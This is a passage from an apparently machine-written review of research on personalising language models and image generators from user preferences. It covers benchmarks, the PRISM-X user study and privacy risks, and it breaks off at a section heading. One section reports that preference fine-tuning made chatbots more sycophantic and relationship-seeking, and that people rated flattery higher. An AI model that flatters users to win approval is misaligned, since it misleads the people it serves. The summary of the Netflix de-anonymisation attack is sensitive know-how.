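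the sum, over past comparisons, of (k⁺ · k − k⁻ · k)

The dot products measure similarity, so an answer's score rises if it resembles what the user chose more than what the user rejected. If those similarities are 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, the adjustment is proportional to +0.4. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels changes it to −0.4. Swapping the labels reversed 78% of this method's correct predictions. The rest could stay the same because the adjustment doesn't always outweigh the shared model's initial score.

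The table shows the percentage of choices that a model with half a billion parameters predicted correctly. In the first two benchmarks, users differ only in which quality they value, such as helpfulness or honesty. PersonalLLM builds its simulated users from combinations of reward models.

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
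| Four comparisons in context | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Fitted user weights | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

With four user types, the model without personalisation scored 8.4 points above chance, which is 60% of the 14 points reached with personalisation. With two types, it did no better than guessing, so the user's comparisons were essential. But pooled training had already taught the model about both types, so the four comparisons only had to show which type the user was. Half of the PersonalLLM test involved users from the training data, so the 61.3% isn't purely a result for new users.

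Scoring a batch of 32 examples took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds. This was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as keeping the comparisons in context, because the model didn't have to process those comparisons again when it scored new answers. It was 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user. These times leave out the initial training, which adjusted all the model's parameters using 7,500 to 15,700 examples from the pool.

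These experiments are too limited to fully support the paper's title, because the models had only half a billion or one billion parameters and were given only four comparisons from each user. The larger chatbots that failed a similar test by Barreto and colleagues date from 2024. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unclear how well those models can infer a person's taste from a long history.

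### Adapting an image generator

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *PAPA* (Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a model by training it directly on a user's feedback as it arrives. It doesn't use a reward model, because fitting one usually takes more preference data than a single user can supply. A second version, EPAPA, needs less computation.

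The method changes the generator, so a service would have to store a set of changes for each user. The code published by Sarkar and colleagues works on handwritten digits and fashion items, which are far simpler than the pictures people usually request. The method may need many more interactions when pictures can differ in style, composition, lighting and subject.

Bai and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and adjust the noise it starts from. Their system generates a picture, scores it with the user's weights, and calculates how to change the noise to raise the score. It repeats this 30 times, so each personalised picture takes more computation than 30 ordinary ones. The system learns from comparisons users have already made, so they answer no new questions.

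Given a profile based on ten of each user's recorded choices, GPT-5.5 chose these pictures over unpersonalised ones 63.0% of the time. The figure was 55.7% for pictures made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt, and 58.5% for the method from *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025). That method trains the generator on many people's preferences so that it can adapt to a new user from a few comparisons. Measures of general image quality showed no consistent improvement, so the pictures probably did fit the described tastes better, but the users themselves never saw them.

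The predictions better show what each source of data contributed, because they concern real people's choices. Accuracy was 69.5% with shared weights and 77.1% with personal ones, so pooled data supplied 72% of the improvement over chance, compared with 92% in the interface study. Even the personal weights start from a set learned from the pooled data.

### When tastes change

T-POP gives a user's first choice as much influence as the sixtieth. If a user's taste reversed after 60 choices, it would take another 60 to cancel them out in a simple average. If each choice counted 5% less than the next one, the new taste would outweigh the old after 14. But the combined weight of all the user's choices would then never exceed that of 20 new ones, so the estimate would stay noisy however long the person used the system.

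Systems that keep the history in context can drop old choices, and so can test-time training, which recalculates its fast weights from whatever comparisons it receives. Deciding which choices to drop is harder, because a few unusual ones may reflect a new taste, a passing mood or a different kind of request, and the system's own output may have influenced them. Qu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave changing preferences to future work. T-POP, as designed, stops collecting feedback once its learning phase ends, so it could not detect a change. To do so, it would have to keep showing users an occasional second answer, and some of those answers would be worse than its best guess.

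## When users disagree enough for personalisation to pay

Collecting twenty to sixty comparisons from a user is wasted effort if they want what everybody else wants. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets to find out when personalisation is worth the effort. They define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of one model for everybody and the consistency of each person's own choices. The retest of chatbot answers suggested that the best possible predictor would get 80% of choices right, so if the shared model gets 64% right, the room is 16 percentage points.

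### Three datasets with different amounts of disagreement

Only one of the three datasets records human choices, which were between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Dong and colleagues used the choices of the five people who had judged the most pairs. P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its creators deliberately gave simulated users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

In PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues used published reward models to simulate users. They expected the models to agree on which answers were good or bad, but to differ in which they preferred when several were good. They simulated more users by taking weighted sums of ten models' scores. Dong and colleagues used eight reward models directly as simulated users.

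| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 33% to 93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 51% to 59% |

On P-SOUPS, even knowing the majority's choice gives almost no help in predicting an individual's. On the Reddit summaries it helps a lot, though less than the table suggests, because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority among the five raters. All five agreed on 51% of pairs, one dissented on 22% and two dissented on 27%. These figures imply that the other four votes would predict a person's choice about 77% of the time, if ties are settled by a coin toss.

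PersonalLLM's 87% is also misleading, because much of the disagreement involves one reward model. That model differed from the majority on 67% of all pairs, which is at least three-quarters of the pairs on which the eight models were not unanimous. Only 16% of pairs had three or more models differing from the majority.

### From one shared model to one per user

Most of the methods train a reward model on top of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. A pooled reward model ignores who made each choice. An individual reward model learns only from one person's comparisons, so other people's tastes don't affect it, but it also can't learn from their comparisons what makes an answer good in general.

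The joint model learns an embedding for each user and combines it with the request. It trains on every comparison with both the embedding of the person who made the choice and an embedding for a generic user, so it can learn both personal and shared preferences. A setting called α determines how much each counts. A simpler version puts a user code in front of the request, and the model learns what the code means.

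Variational preference learning, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), infers a hidden list of numbers, z, for each user from their choices. An encoder takes some of the user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible values for z. A decoder then scores answers using z. The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder can use their comparisons as soon as they make them.

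*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small separate network and trains it across groups to predict each group's other preferences from a few labelled examples. The trained network can then make predictions for a new group from that group's examples, without changing its parameters. Dong and colleagues treated each user as a group.

### What sharing data added

The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly with the most training data available.

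| Method | Reddit summaries (people) | PersonalLLM (synthetic) | P-SOUPS (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 64 | 74 | 49 |
| One model per user | 62 | 86 | 80 |
| Joint model with user embeddings | 68 | 88 | 86 |
| Variational preference learning | 64 | 74 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation | 59 | 81 | 51 |

The joint model beat the pooled model by 4 points on human choices between Reddit summaries, 14 on PersonalLLM and 37 on P-SOUPS. Gains rose with disagreement, as Dong and colleagues predicted, although three datasets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The pooled model achieved 78% of the joint model's improvement over guessing on the Reddit summaries, 63% on PersonalLLM and none on P-SOUPS.

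Room, as formally defined, predicts these gains less well than the majority votes do. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If 90% is the ceiling, the Reddit summaries have 26 points of room (90 − 64). PersonalLLM also has 26 points (100 − 74), because its simulated users never contradict themselves, yet it gained more than three times as much. About 13 of the Reddit summaries' 26 points arise because the pooled model predicts less accurately than the other raters' votes would. That part of the gap reflects poor knowledge of what people in general like, and a better pooled model could close it.

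A joint model trained on all users' data scored 2 to 6 points higher than individual models trained on each user's data alone. But with only 1,000 training examples on P-SOUPS, the joint model scored 55% and the individual models 74%, because other people's choices lowered its score until it had enough data to distinguish users with opposite tastes. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 65% of the five Reddit raters' choices without training on any of their comparisons, more than their individual models did with 35,000 examples.

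Variational preference learning did no better than pooling on two datasets. On PersonalLLM its accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for each of the eight users. The decoder may have learned to ignore z, a known failure called posterior collapse, or the results may contain a copying error. The eighth method retrieved a user's three most similar past comparisons and put them in the prompt. It scored between 48% and 51% everywhere, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of a seven-billion-parameter model.

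### New users and a user in the minority

Dong and colleagues also gave the systems 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user. The pooled model predicted 74% of these users' choices without adapting. The individual model of the most similar earlier user predicted 73% with 30 comparisons, 74% with 100 and 75% with 300. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices slightly lowered its accuracy, to between 71% and 73%.

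With 30 comparisons, the measured agreement between two users has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which makes it easy to pick the wrong match. With 300, the error falls to 2.5 points, but copying the closest match still barely helped, probably because none of the few earlier users was similar enough. A mixture of several users, like the one in the interface study, can represent someone whose preferences fall between theirs.

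Group preference optimisation reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, matching an individual model trained on the new user's full dataset. The result hasn't carried over to people. In *One Adapts to Any*, the same method predicted 64.2% of new users' choices on PRISM, the same as a pooled model, and 68.6% on the Reddit summaries, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model.

The pooled model predicted only 35% of the choices made by the reward model that usually disagreed with the majority, so the opposite of its recommendations would have suited this user better. This user's individual model predicted 71%, and the joint model, which had the best average, predicted 57%. Six of the eight users did better with the joint model than with their own models, one lost 3 points and the minority user lost 14. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the joint model and might never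 notice the minority user's loss.

### The cost to safety and reasoning

Training on preferences can also damage a model's other abilities, which Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. They measured it with RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores a safe or correct answer above a worse one. They report that scores fell by up to 20% after personalisation, but the averages for pooled and individual models suggest that something other than personalisation caused the drop.

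| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 |
| Reddit summaries, pooled | 87 | 83 |
| Reddit summaries, individual | 93 | 84 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83 | 75 |
| PersonalLLM, individual | 88 | 83 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 82 | 77 |

Models fine-tuned for individual users lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Pooled models trained on the same datasets lost more in every case, up to 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. These losses therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on these preferences, especially when users contradict one another, rather than from giving each user a separate model. Still, a service that fine-tunes a model for every user would have to check each one. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters unsafe answers.

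RewardBench tests how a model scores answers, not what a chatbot writes. If the model's safety accuracy drops, a chatbot trained on its scores could behave worse, but Dong and colleagues didn't train one.

### Two newer methods on new users

Two methods from 2026 give each user a personal mix of shared scoring functions, as the reward-feature model does, but try to make better use of a few comparisons. Meta reward modelling, from *One Adapts to Any*, learns good starting weights for each user's mix. In training, it takes one small step from these weights using a tenth of a person's comparisons, then tests the result on the rest. It adjusts the starting weights and the shared functions so that this step works well for as many people as possible, with extra emphasis on people whose preferences it predicts badly. A new user starts from the same weights, which keeps the first few answers from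 pulling the prediction far from the average.

The learned start accounts for most of the benefit. Without it, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.2%. Using two shared functions instead of one helped only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With one function, a positive user weight can't change which answer ranks higher, so the slight gain from the second function roughly measures what personal weights contributed.

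The encoder in variational reward factorisation (VRF) turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's preferences with its own variance, then gives more weight to the more precise estimates. For example, if a clear choice puts a user at 1 on some scale with variance 1, and an ambiguous choice puts them at 0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.8. The system compares this estimate with 8 or 12 preference styles learned from the pool and gives the nearest styles the most weight.

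VRF also makes more cautious predictions when those styles disagree. Suppose one style gives answer A a lead of 2 and an equally weighted style gives it a lead of 0. The average lead of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers A, but VRF lowers it to 70%. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results was 2.7 points for VRF and 8.4 for a pooled model.

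The table shows accuracy on new users, in per cent. PersonalLLM and PRISM users had supplied about nine comparisons each, and Reddit raters 50.

| Data | Method | Pooled model | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users (synthetic) | VRF | 90.5 | 95.1 | 4.6 |
| PersonalLLM, least varied users (synthetic) | VRF | 94.6 | 96.4 | 1.8 |
| Reddit summaries (people) | VRF | 60.4 | 62.4 | 2.0 |
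| Reddit summaries (people) | Meta reward modelling | 68.2 | 69.5 | 1.3 |
| PRISM (people) | VRF | 60.2 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| PRISM (people) | Meta reward modelling | 64.2 | 64.9 | 0.7 |

For meta reward modelling, the table gives scores for the version built on the same pretrained reward model as most of the other methods. A version built on a newer reward model scored 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on the Reddit summaries, but some of that gain comes from the better starting model.

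With real people, pooled data supplied 84% to 95% of the improvement over guessing. Most earlier personalised methods didn't match the pooled model. *One Adapts to Any* tested six of them on PRISM, and only one beat the pooled model on new users, by 0.3 points.

A better general model improved results more than either form of personalisation. On the Reddit summaries, the pooled baseline for meta reward modelling scored 5.8 points higher than VRF did after personalising, although the studies may have used different raters. That baseline used Skywork-Reward, an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on other people's preferences, while VRF started from a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Size explains little of the difference, since enlarging VRF's language model to eight billion parameters raised its accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points.

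The synthetic results depend heavily on which answers users compare. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, each PersonalLLM pair contains a user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of eight. Such pairs often differ in general quality, so a pooled model does well even when tastes vary. Models without personalisation scored 74% on the PersonalLLM pairs that Dong and colleagues used and 49% in the study of test-time training. Developers can therefore raise or lower how much personalisation could improve accuracy on a dataset by choosing different pairs.

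Low scores for the worst-served users can also be due to chance when each user has few test pairs. Meta reward modelling predicted only 37.9% of choices for the worst-scoring tenth of new PRISM users. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each user had nine test pairs, about the number in the VRF study, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%. Finding users whom a system consistently fails takes many more choices from each person.

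### Disagreement between judges

Predicting choices is only a step towards writing answers that people prefer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five language models write generic answers and personalised ones that used facts about real chatbot users, which people had judged relevant. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones.

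The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, who might have liked the answers more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem because its 87 participants judged answers to their own questions. They preferred the answer that drew on their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about the same. When the researchers told the models to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

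In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.33 between two people's ratings. Because of this disagreement, even a perfect predictor of their shared view would, by a standard formula, correlate at only about 0.77 with the average of three ratings. Trained reward models reached about 0.3 and the best language-model judge about 0.37, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain their poor results.

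That calculation treats all disagreement as noise. Some of it may be real differences in taste, which averaging removes along with the errors. A system that suited each annotator perfectly could then score worse against the average than one that suited nobody in particular. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that, ideally, the person an answer is personalised for should judge it.

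Language models are a poor substitute for that person. When judging which facts about a user should affect an answer, models agreed with one another more (average kappa 0.60) than people did (0.43), but agreed less with people (0.30). They marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while people marked about 20%. Several models also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the human annotators' ratings. A simulated test can therefore produce consistent scores and still give high scores to personalisation that people don't want.

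How much personalisation could improve predictions is hard to measure, even when people judge their own answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that a model with one set of weights for everyone predicted 72.8% of new participants' strong preferences. In a retest, participants repeated their strong preferences often enough to imply a ceiling of about 85% for any model, so personalisation could add up to about 12 points. But the retest covered only 46 strong preferences. With a 95% margin of error, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74% to 93%, and the possible gain anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

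*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no clear split between good and bad raters. Removing a few careless raters therefore wouldn't solve the problem of inconsistent ratings. To find out how much personalisation could add, developers need repeated choices from ordinary users, including the inconsistent ones.

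## A test with 530 people: pooled against personal fine-tuning

Few of the experiments so far asked real people to judge a model fitted to them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings that people had given in 2023, then had 530 of them judge the models two years later. Each person compared a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings with one that also had a component fitted to them, without knowing which was which. People liked both better than a model without this training, but the personal component made only a small difference.

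### About 45 ratings per person

The training data came from PRISM, the chatbot dataset behind several results in earlier sections. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected it from 1,500 people in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the person and two about something controversial. The person wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four of 21 chatbots, and rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Only the highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn for the person to rate. Participants took 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, so total pay was about £15,750.

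This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 45 per person, but more than half of them are little help in learning people's tastes. The 8,011 conversations had 27,172 turns, so 19,161 turns came after the opening one. Those later turns supplied 38,322 ratings, all from comparing two replies by the same chatbot, which were more alike than replies from different chatbots. The remaining ratings, about 20 per person from five or six opening messages, compare different chatbots.

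Researchers use PRISM so often because there are few alternatives. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public dataset that identifies and describes its raters, records numerical ratings and includes several replies to each message. But not everyone in it supplied suitable data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only 723 of the 1,500 people to test personalised reward models.

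*PEARL* also reports that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and treats this as evidence of substantial disagreement. But a generous rater and a harsh one can have very different averages and still prefer the same replies. Better evidence of disagreement is that no chatbot was the first choice of a majority. Even the most popular one among US participants was chosen first only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

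### The four models

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned to please people in general. The pooled model was the same model trained further with DPO on all the PRISM comparisons, without taking into account who made each one.

The personal model used personalised DPO, or P-DPO, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. This method places a user embedding, here as long as ten tokens, in front of each request. The embedding is a mixture of ten components shared by all users, so ten user weights describe each person. Training adjusts the weights, the components and the language model together. The penalty for each comparison is

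−α · log sigmoid(β · d_user) − (1 − α) · log sigmoid(β · d_generic)

Here d is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since training began, minus the same change for the rejected answer. The method calculates d once with the user's embedding and once with a generic embedding that represents all users. In PRISM-X, α and β were both 0.5.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one when the model uses the person's embedding, but has changed neither probability when it uses the generic embedding. Then d_user is log 4, or 1.39, and d_generic is 0. The two parts of the penalty are 0.41 and 0.69 before weighting, and the weighted total is 0.55. Further training can reduce the penalty by changing the person's weights or by changing what the model does for everyone. The joint model that Dong and colleagues tested balances personal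 and shared preferences in the same way.

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training with one shared reward amounts to a majority vote, which is especially bad for minorities. In the earlier example where 70% of people always pick the short answer, the fitted model's estimate is 30 points off for the majority and 70 points off for the minority. If the minority shrinks to 10%, the estimate is 90 points off for its members. One might therefore expect the personal model to do much better in a population as varied as PRISM's.

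P-DPO gives new users the generic embedding, so they start with an approximation of the population average. PRISM-X did not test this cold start, because everyone who returned was already in the training data. It did not test online adaptation either, since the personal model did not learn from the new conversations.

The fourth model received a written description of the user in its prompt. For some participants, the description contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. The prompted model was either the same 8-billion-parameter Llama or one with 70 billion.

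### Choices, rankings and ratings

Each participant completed four rounds on different kinds of subject, including emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They wrote one message, saw all four models' replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

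People chose the personal model's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the generic one. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models being compared were equally good, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Measure, compared with the generic model | Pooled | Personal | Probability |
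|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.31 times | 1.46 times | 0.054 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 times | 1.70 times | 0.31 |
| Rating out of 100 | +4.33 | +5.78 | 0.035 |
| Weekly payment | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | 0.052 |

Pooled training accounted for 75% of the personal model's lead over the generic model in ratings and 66% of its lead in first choices. The generic model had already learned from many people's preferences, so these figures understate the total contribution of pooled data.

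The personal model did slightly better than the pooled one on every measure. Its ratings were 1.46 points higher before rounding, while one person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points. After a conversation, someone had an estimated 51% chance of ranking the personal model above the pooled one, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

The one significant difference, in ratings, also depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations included an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these than the others. The gap was 1.46 points when Kirk and colleagues corrected for the errors statistically. It was 0.9 points when they instead dropped the affected conversations, 0.7 when they dropped every round that contained an error, and 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen one. The standard error is about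 0.7 points, so none of these three smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero.

### The advantage of longer replies

The fine-tuned models may also have done well because they wrote more. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so the 49 extra characters over the generic model would multiply them by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). This would account for most of the pooled model's advantage of 1.31.

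The next table shows what remains after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Measure, compared with the generic model | Pooled, adjusted | Personal, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.02 times | 1.14 times |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| Rating out of 100 | +2.54 | +3.26 |

In first choices, the pooled model loses nearly all its advantage and the personal model keeps some, though the 95% confidence interval for the personal model runs from 1.00 to 1.29. Kirk and colleagues conclude that fitting the model to individuals has benefits beyond longer text. The other two measures support this conclusion less. In the rankings, the adjusted odds are the same for both models. In the ratings, each model loses slightly more than 40% of its lead, and the gap between them halves to 0.7 points.

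The adjustment may also remove too much. A longer reply can be better because it contains more useful detail. And people may write more to a model they like, which makes the model's side of the conversation longer too.

### More flattery after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changed the content of replies as well as their length. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the generic and prompted models on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity.

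People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, a point of sycophancy with 2.3 and a point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. If the traits caused the higher ratings, the rise in specificity added about 2.2 points, the rise in sycophancy 1.1 and the rise in relationship-seeking 0.7. The fine-tuned models led the other two by about 6.9 points on average, so sycophancy would explain around a sixth of their lead.

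The personal model was the most sycophantic of the four on average, but the main increase came from training on preferences, with or without a personal component. Developers of deployed chatbots face the same problem when they train on users' approval. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward within minutes may harm them over months, but their experiment was too short to test this.

### Little to learn, or too little to learn from

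The small gap between the personal and pooled models could mean that a person's own data adds little once a model has learned from a varied population. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in ratings is 0.1 to 2.8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely with these data and this method. Meta reward modelling and variational reward factorisation also gained little on PRISM.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, because it can learn which replies suit which requests. If people who ask about abortion tend to want balanced answers and people who ask for recipes want short ones, the pooled model can give both groups what they want without any information about who is asking. This would benefit returning participants who raised the same subjects as before.

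Alternatively, the data may have been too sparse and too old to show what personal training can do. *EXACT* (2026) reports that separate reward models for ten PRISM users, each fitted to about 20 comparisons, predicted between 50% and 59% of choices, depending on the underlying language model. That is close to guessing. Yet Bai and colleagues improved predictions of people's choices between images with a similar amount of data. PRISM's ratings may be less useful because they cover unrelated subjects and many of them compare similar replies.

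The age of the preference data seems a weaker explanation. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But people's general statements are an imperfect guide to their choices. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people said they valued and those they said had influenced their choices in conversation. The share of participants using a chatbot every day also rose from 5% to 32% between the two studies, and that experience could have changed what they looked for in a reply.

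Model size could also affect the results. Both fine-tuned models had eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might make better use of the same ratings, or its replies might suit everyone well enough that personal differences would matter less.

Some of the 1.46 points may not come from personal data. The personal model had an extra input and a different training objective, either of which could have improved its replies for everyone. The researchers could have tested this by giving participants replies generated with the generic embedding or with a stranger's, much like the swap in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. Without that test, the results support only the conclusion that, for these people, adding about 45 old ratings of their own to a pool of 68,371 brought at most a small improvement.

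### Demographics in place of interaction

The test produced no evidence that developers could replace a person's ratings with a short description of that person and get equally good results. Participants rated the model prompted with such a description 3.61 points below the generic model, though the gap shrank to 1.96 points after adjustment for length and disappeared in the choices and rankings.

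The prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 6.0 points lower than the prompted smaller one, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the prompting conditions minimal. That gap is larger than either fine-tuned model's lead over the generic one. The smaller model averaged about 58 with a description and 59 without, so the description made little difference to its ratings. Kirk and colleagues did not test the 70-billion-parameter model without a description, so it is unclear whether the description or the model caused the low ratings.

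Demographics alone scored 0.9 points lower than demographics plus a profile based on past interaction, a difference within the 2.8-point margin of error. These models may have been unable to use the written profile well, so the result doesn't mean that age, gender and employment contain as much information as someone's past choices.

Studies that predict individual judgements suggest that people's choices contain more information than their demographics. In tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, when the model already had a code identifying each rater, adding the rater's age, gender, race and education made no substantial difference to accuracy.

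Leaving demographics out doesn't make a model neutral, however. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open-weight models to judge texts on three subjective tasks. With no description of the annotator, the models best reproduced the judgements of White, college-educated people. The researchers identify instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, as a possible cause. A model's default guess about a new user may therefore be closer to the average of one group than to that of the whole population.

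Demographics are more useful for checking who is in the pool. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of PRISM participants choose a chatbot for everyone. A choice made by 100 white participants suited the whole population slightly better than one made by 100 representative participants, but it left non-white people worse off. Race is a poor guide to what any one person wants, but a developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed this effect on non-white people.

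### Simulated participants

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

The simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.99 and 0.98). But with only four models, a method can achieve this by getting just the large differences right. The version that read real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while people ranked them the other way round, and this is the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

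| Method of identifying a person's favourite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings from the same round | 68.8% |

The odds reported earlier imply that people ranked the personal model first in about a third of rounds. Someone who always guessed the personal model would therefore have done as well as the simulated users that held their own conversations. Simulated users that read the real conversations did about eight points better. The 68.8% figure compares rankings and ratings that people gave within minutes of each other, so it isn't a strict ceiling. People might be less consistent if they were retested days later.

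Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. Simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias largely cancelled out in the overall scores, but it still distorted individual judgements.

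The simulated users were also poor conversation partners for testing a chatbot. They kept to general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. They also often flattered the chatbot, which real people rarely did. The fine-tuned models' next replies became more sycophantic when a real person did, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did.

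These results are for GPT-4o used as a simulator with a simple description, and better simulators already exist. The results are still a reason to be cautious about personalisation methods that, like CAPE, were tested only on simulated users.

### Which methods people accept

After the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table shows average acceptability on a scale from 0 to 100.

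| What the system learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues class the first two methods as active, because the user deliberately provides the information, and the rest as passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Part of this gap comes from including the camera-based method, without which the passive average would be about 58. The participants had also volunteered twice for a study that asked them to rate answers, so they may mind the effort less than most users.

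Chat history takes no extra effort to provide, and participants thought it would be nearly as useful as their own ratings (71 against 74). They were less comfortable with it (62 against 75) and scored it lower for control (58 against 70).

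## Privacy: what pooled data and personal histories reveal

People in the PRISM-X test were more comfortable with a chatbot learning from their ratings than from their chat history, but ratings alone can identify someone. In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict film ratings. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for competitors to use. It removed the names but kept each subscriber's ratings and dates together. Netflix told customers that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

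Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that subscribers could be identified from their film ratings in an anonymised dataset. An attacker who had eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them completely wrong, and the dates to within 14 days could pick out the right record for 99% of subscribers. Two ratings with dates to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular. These figures assume that the attacker knows the ratings exactly, except for the wrong ones.

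The attack scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if that record is well ahead of the second best. So little information is enough because few people have rated the same rare films. If one subscriber in 1,000 has rated a film, that is about 480 people in the data. If a second film is equally rare and its audience is unrelated, on average fewer than one of those 480 will have rated it too.

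Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two very strong matches. One person's Netflix record included ratings of political documentaries, religious films and gay-themed dramas. The researchers used these to guess at political and religious views that the person's IMDb ratings did not reveal. Such guesses could be wrong, since a rating of a religious film may reflect the acting.

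### What a rater label gives away

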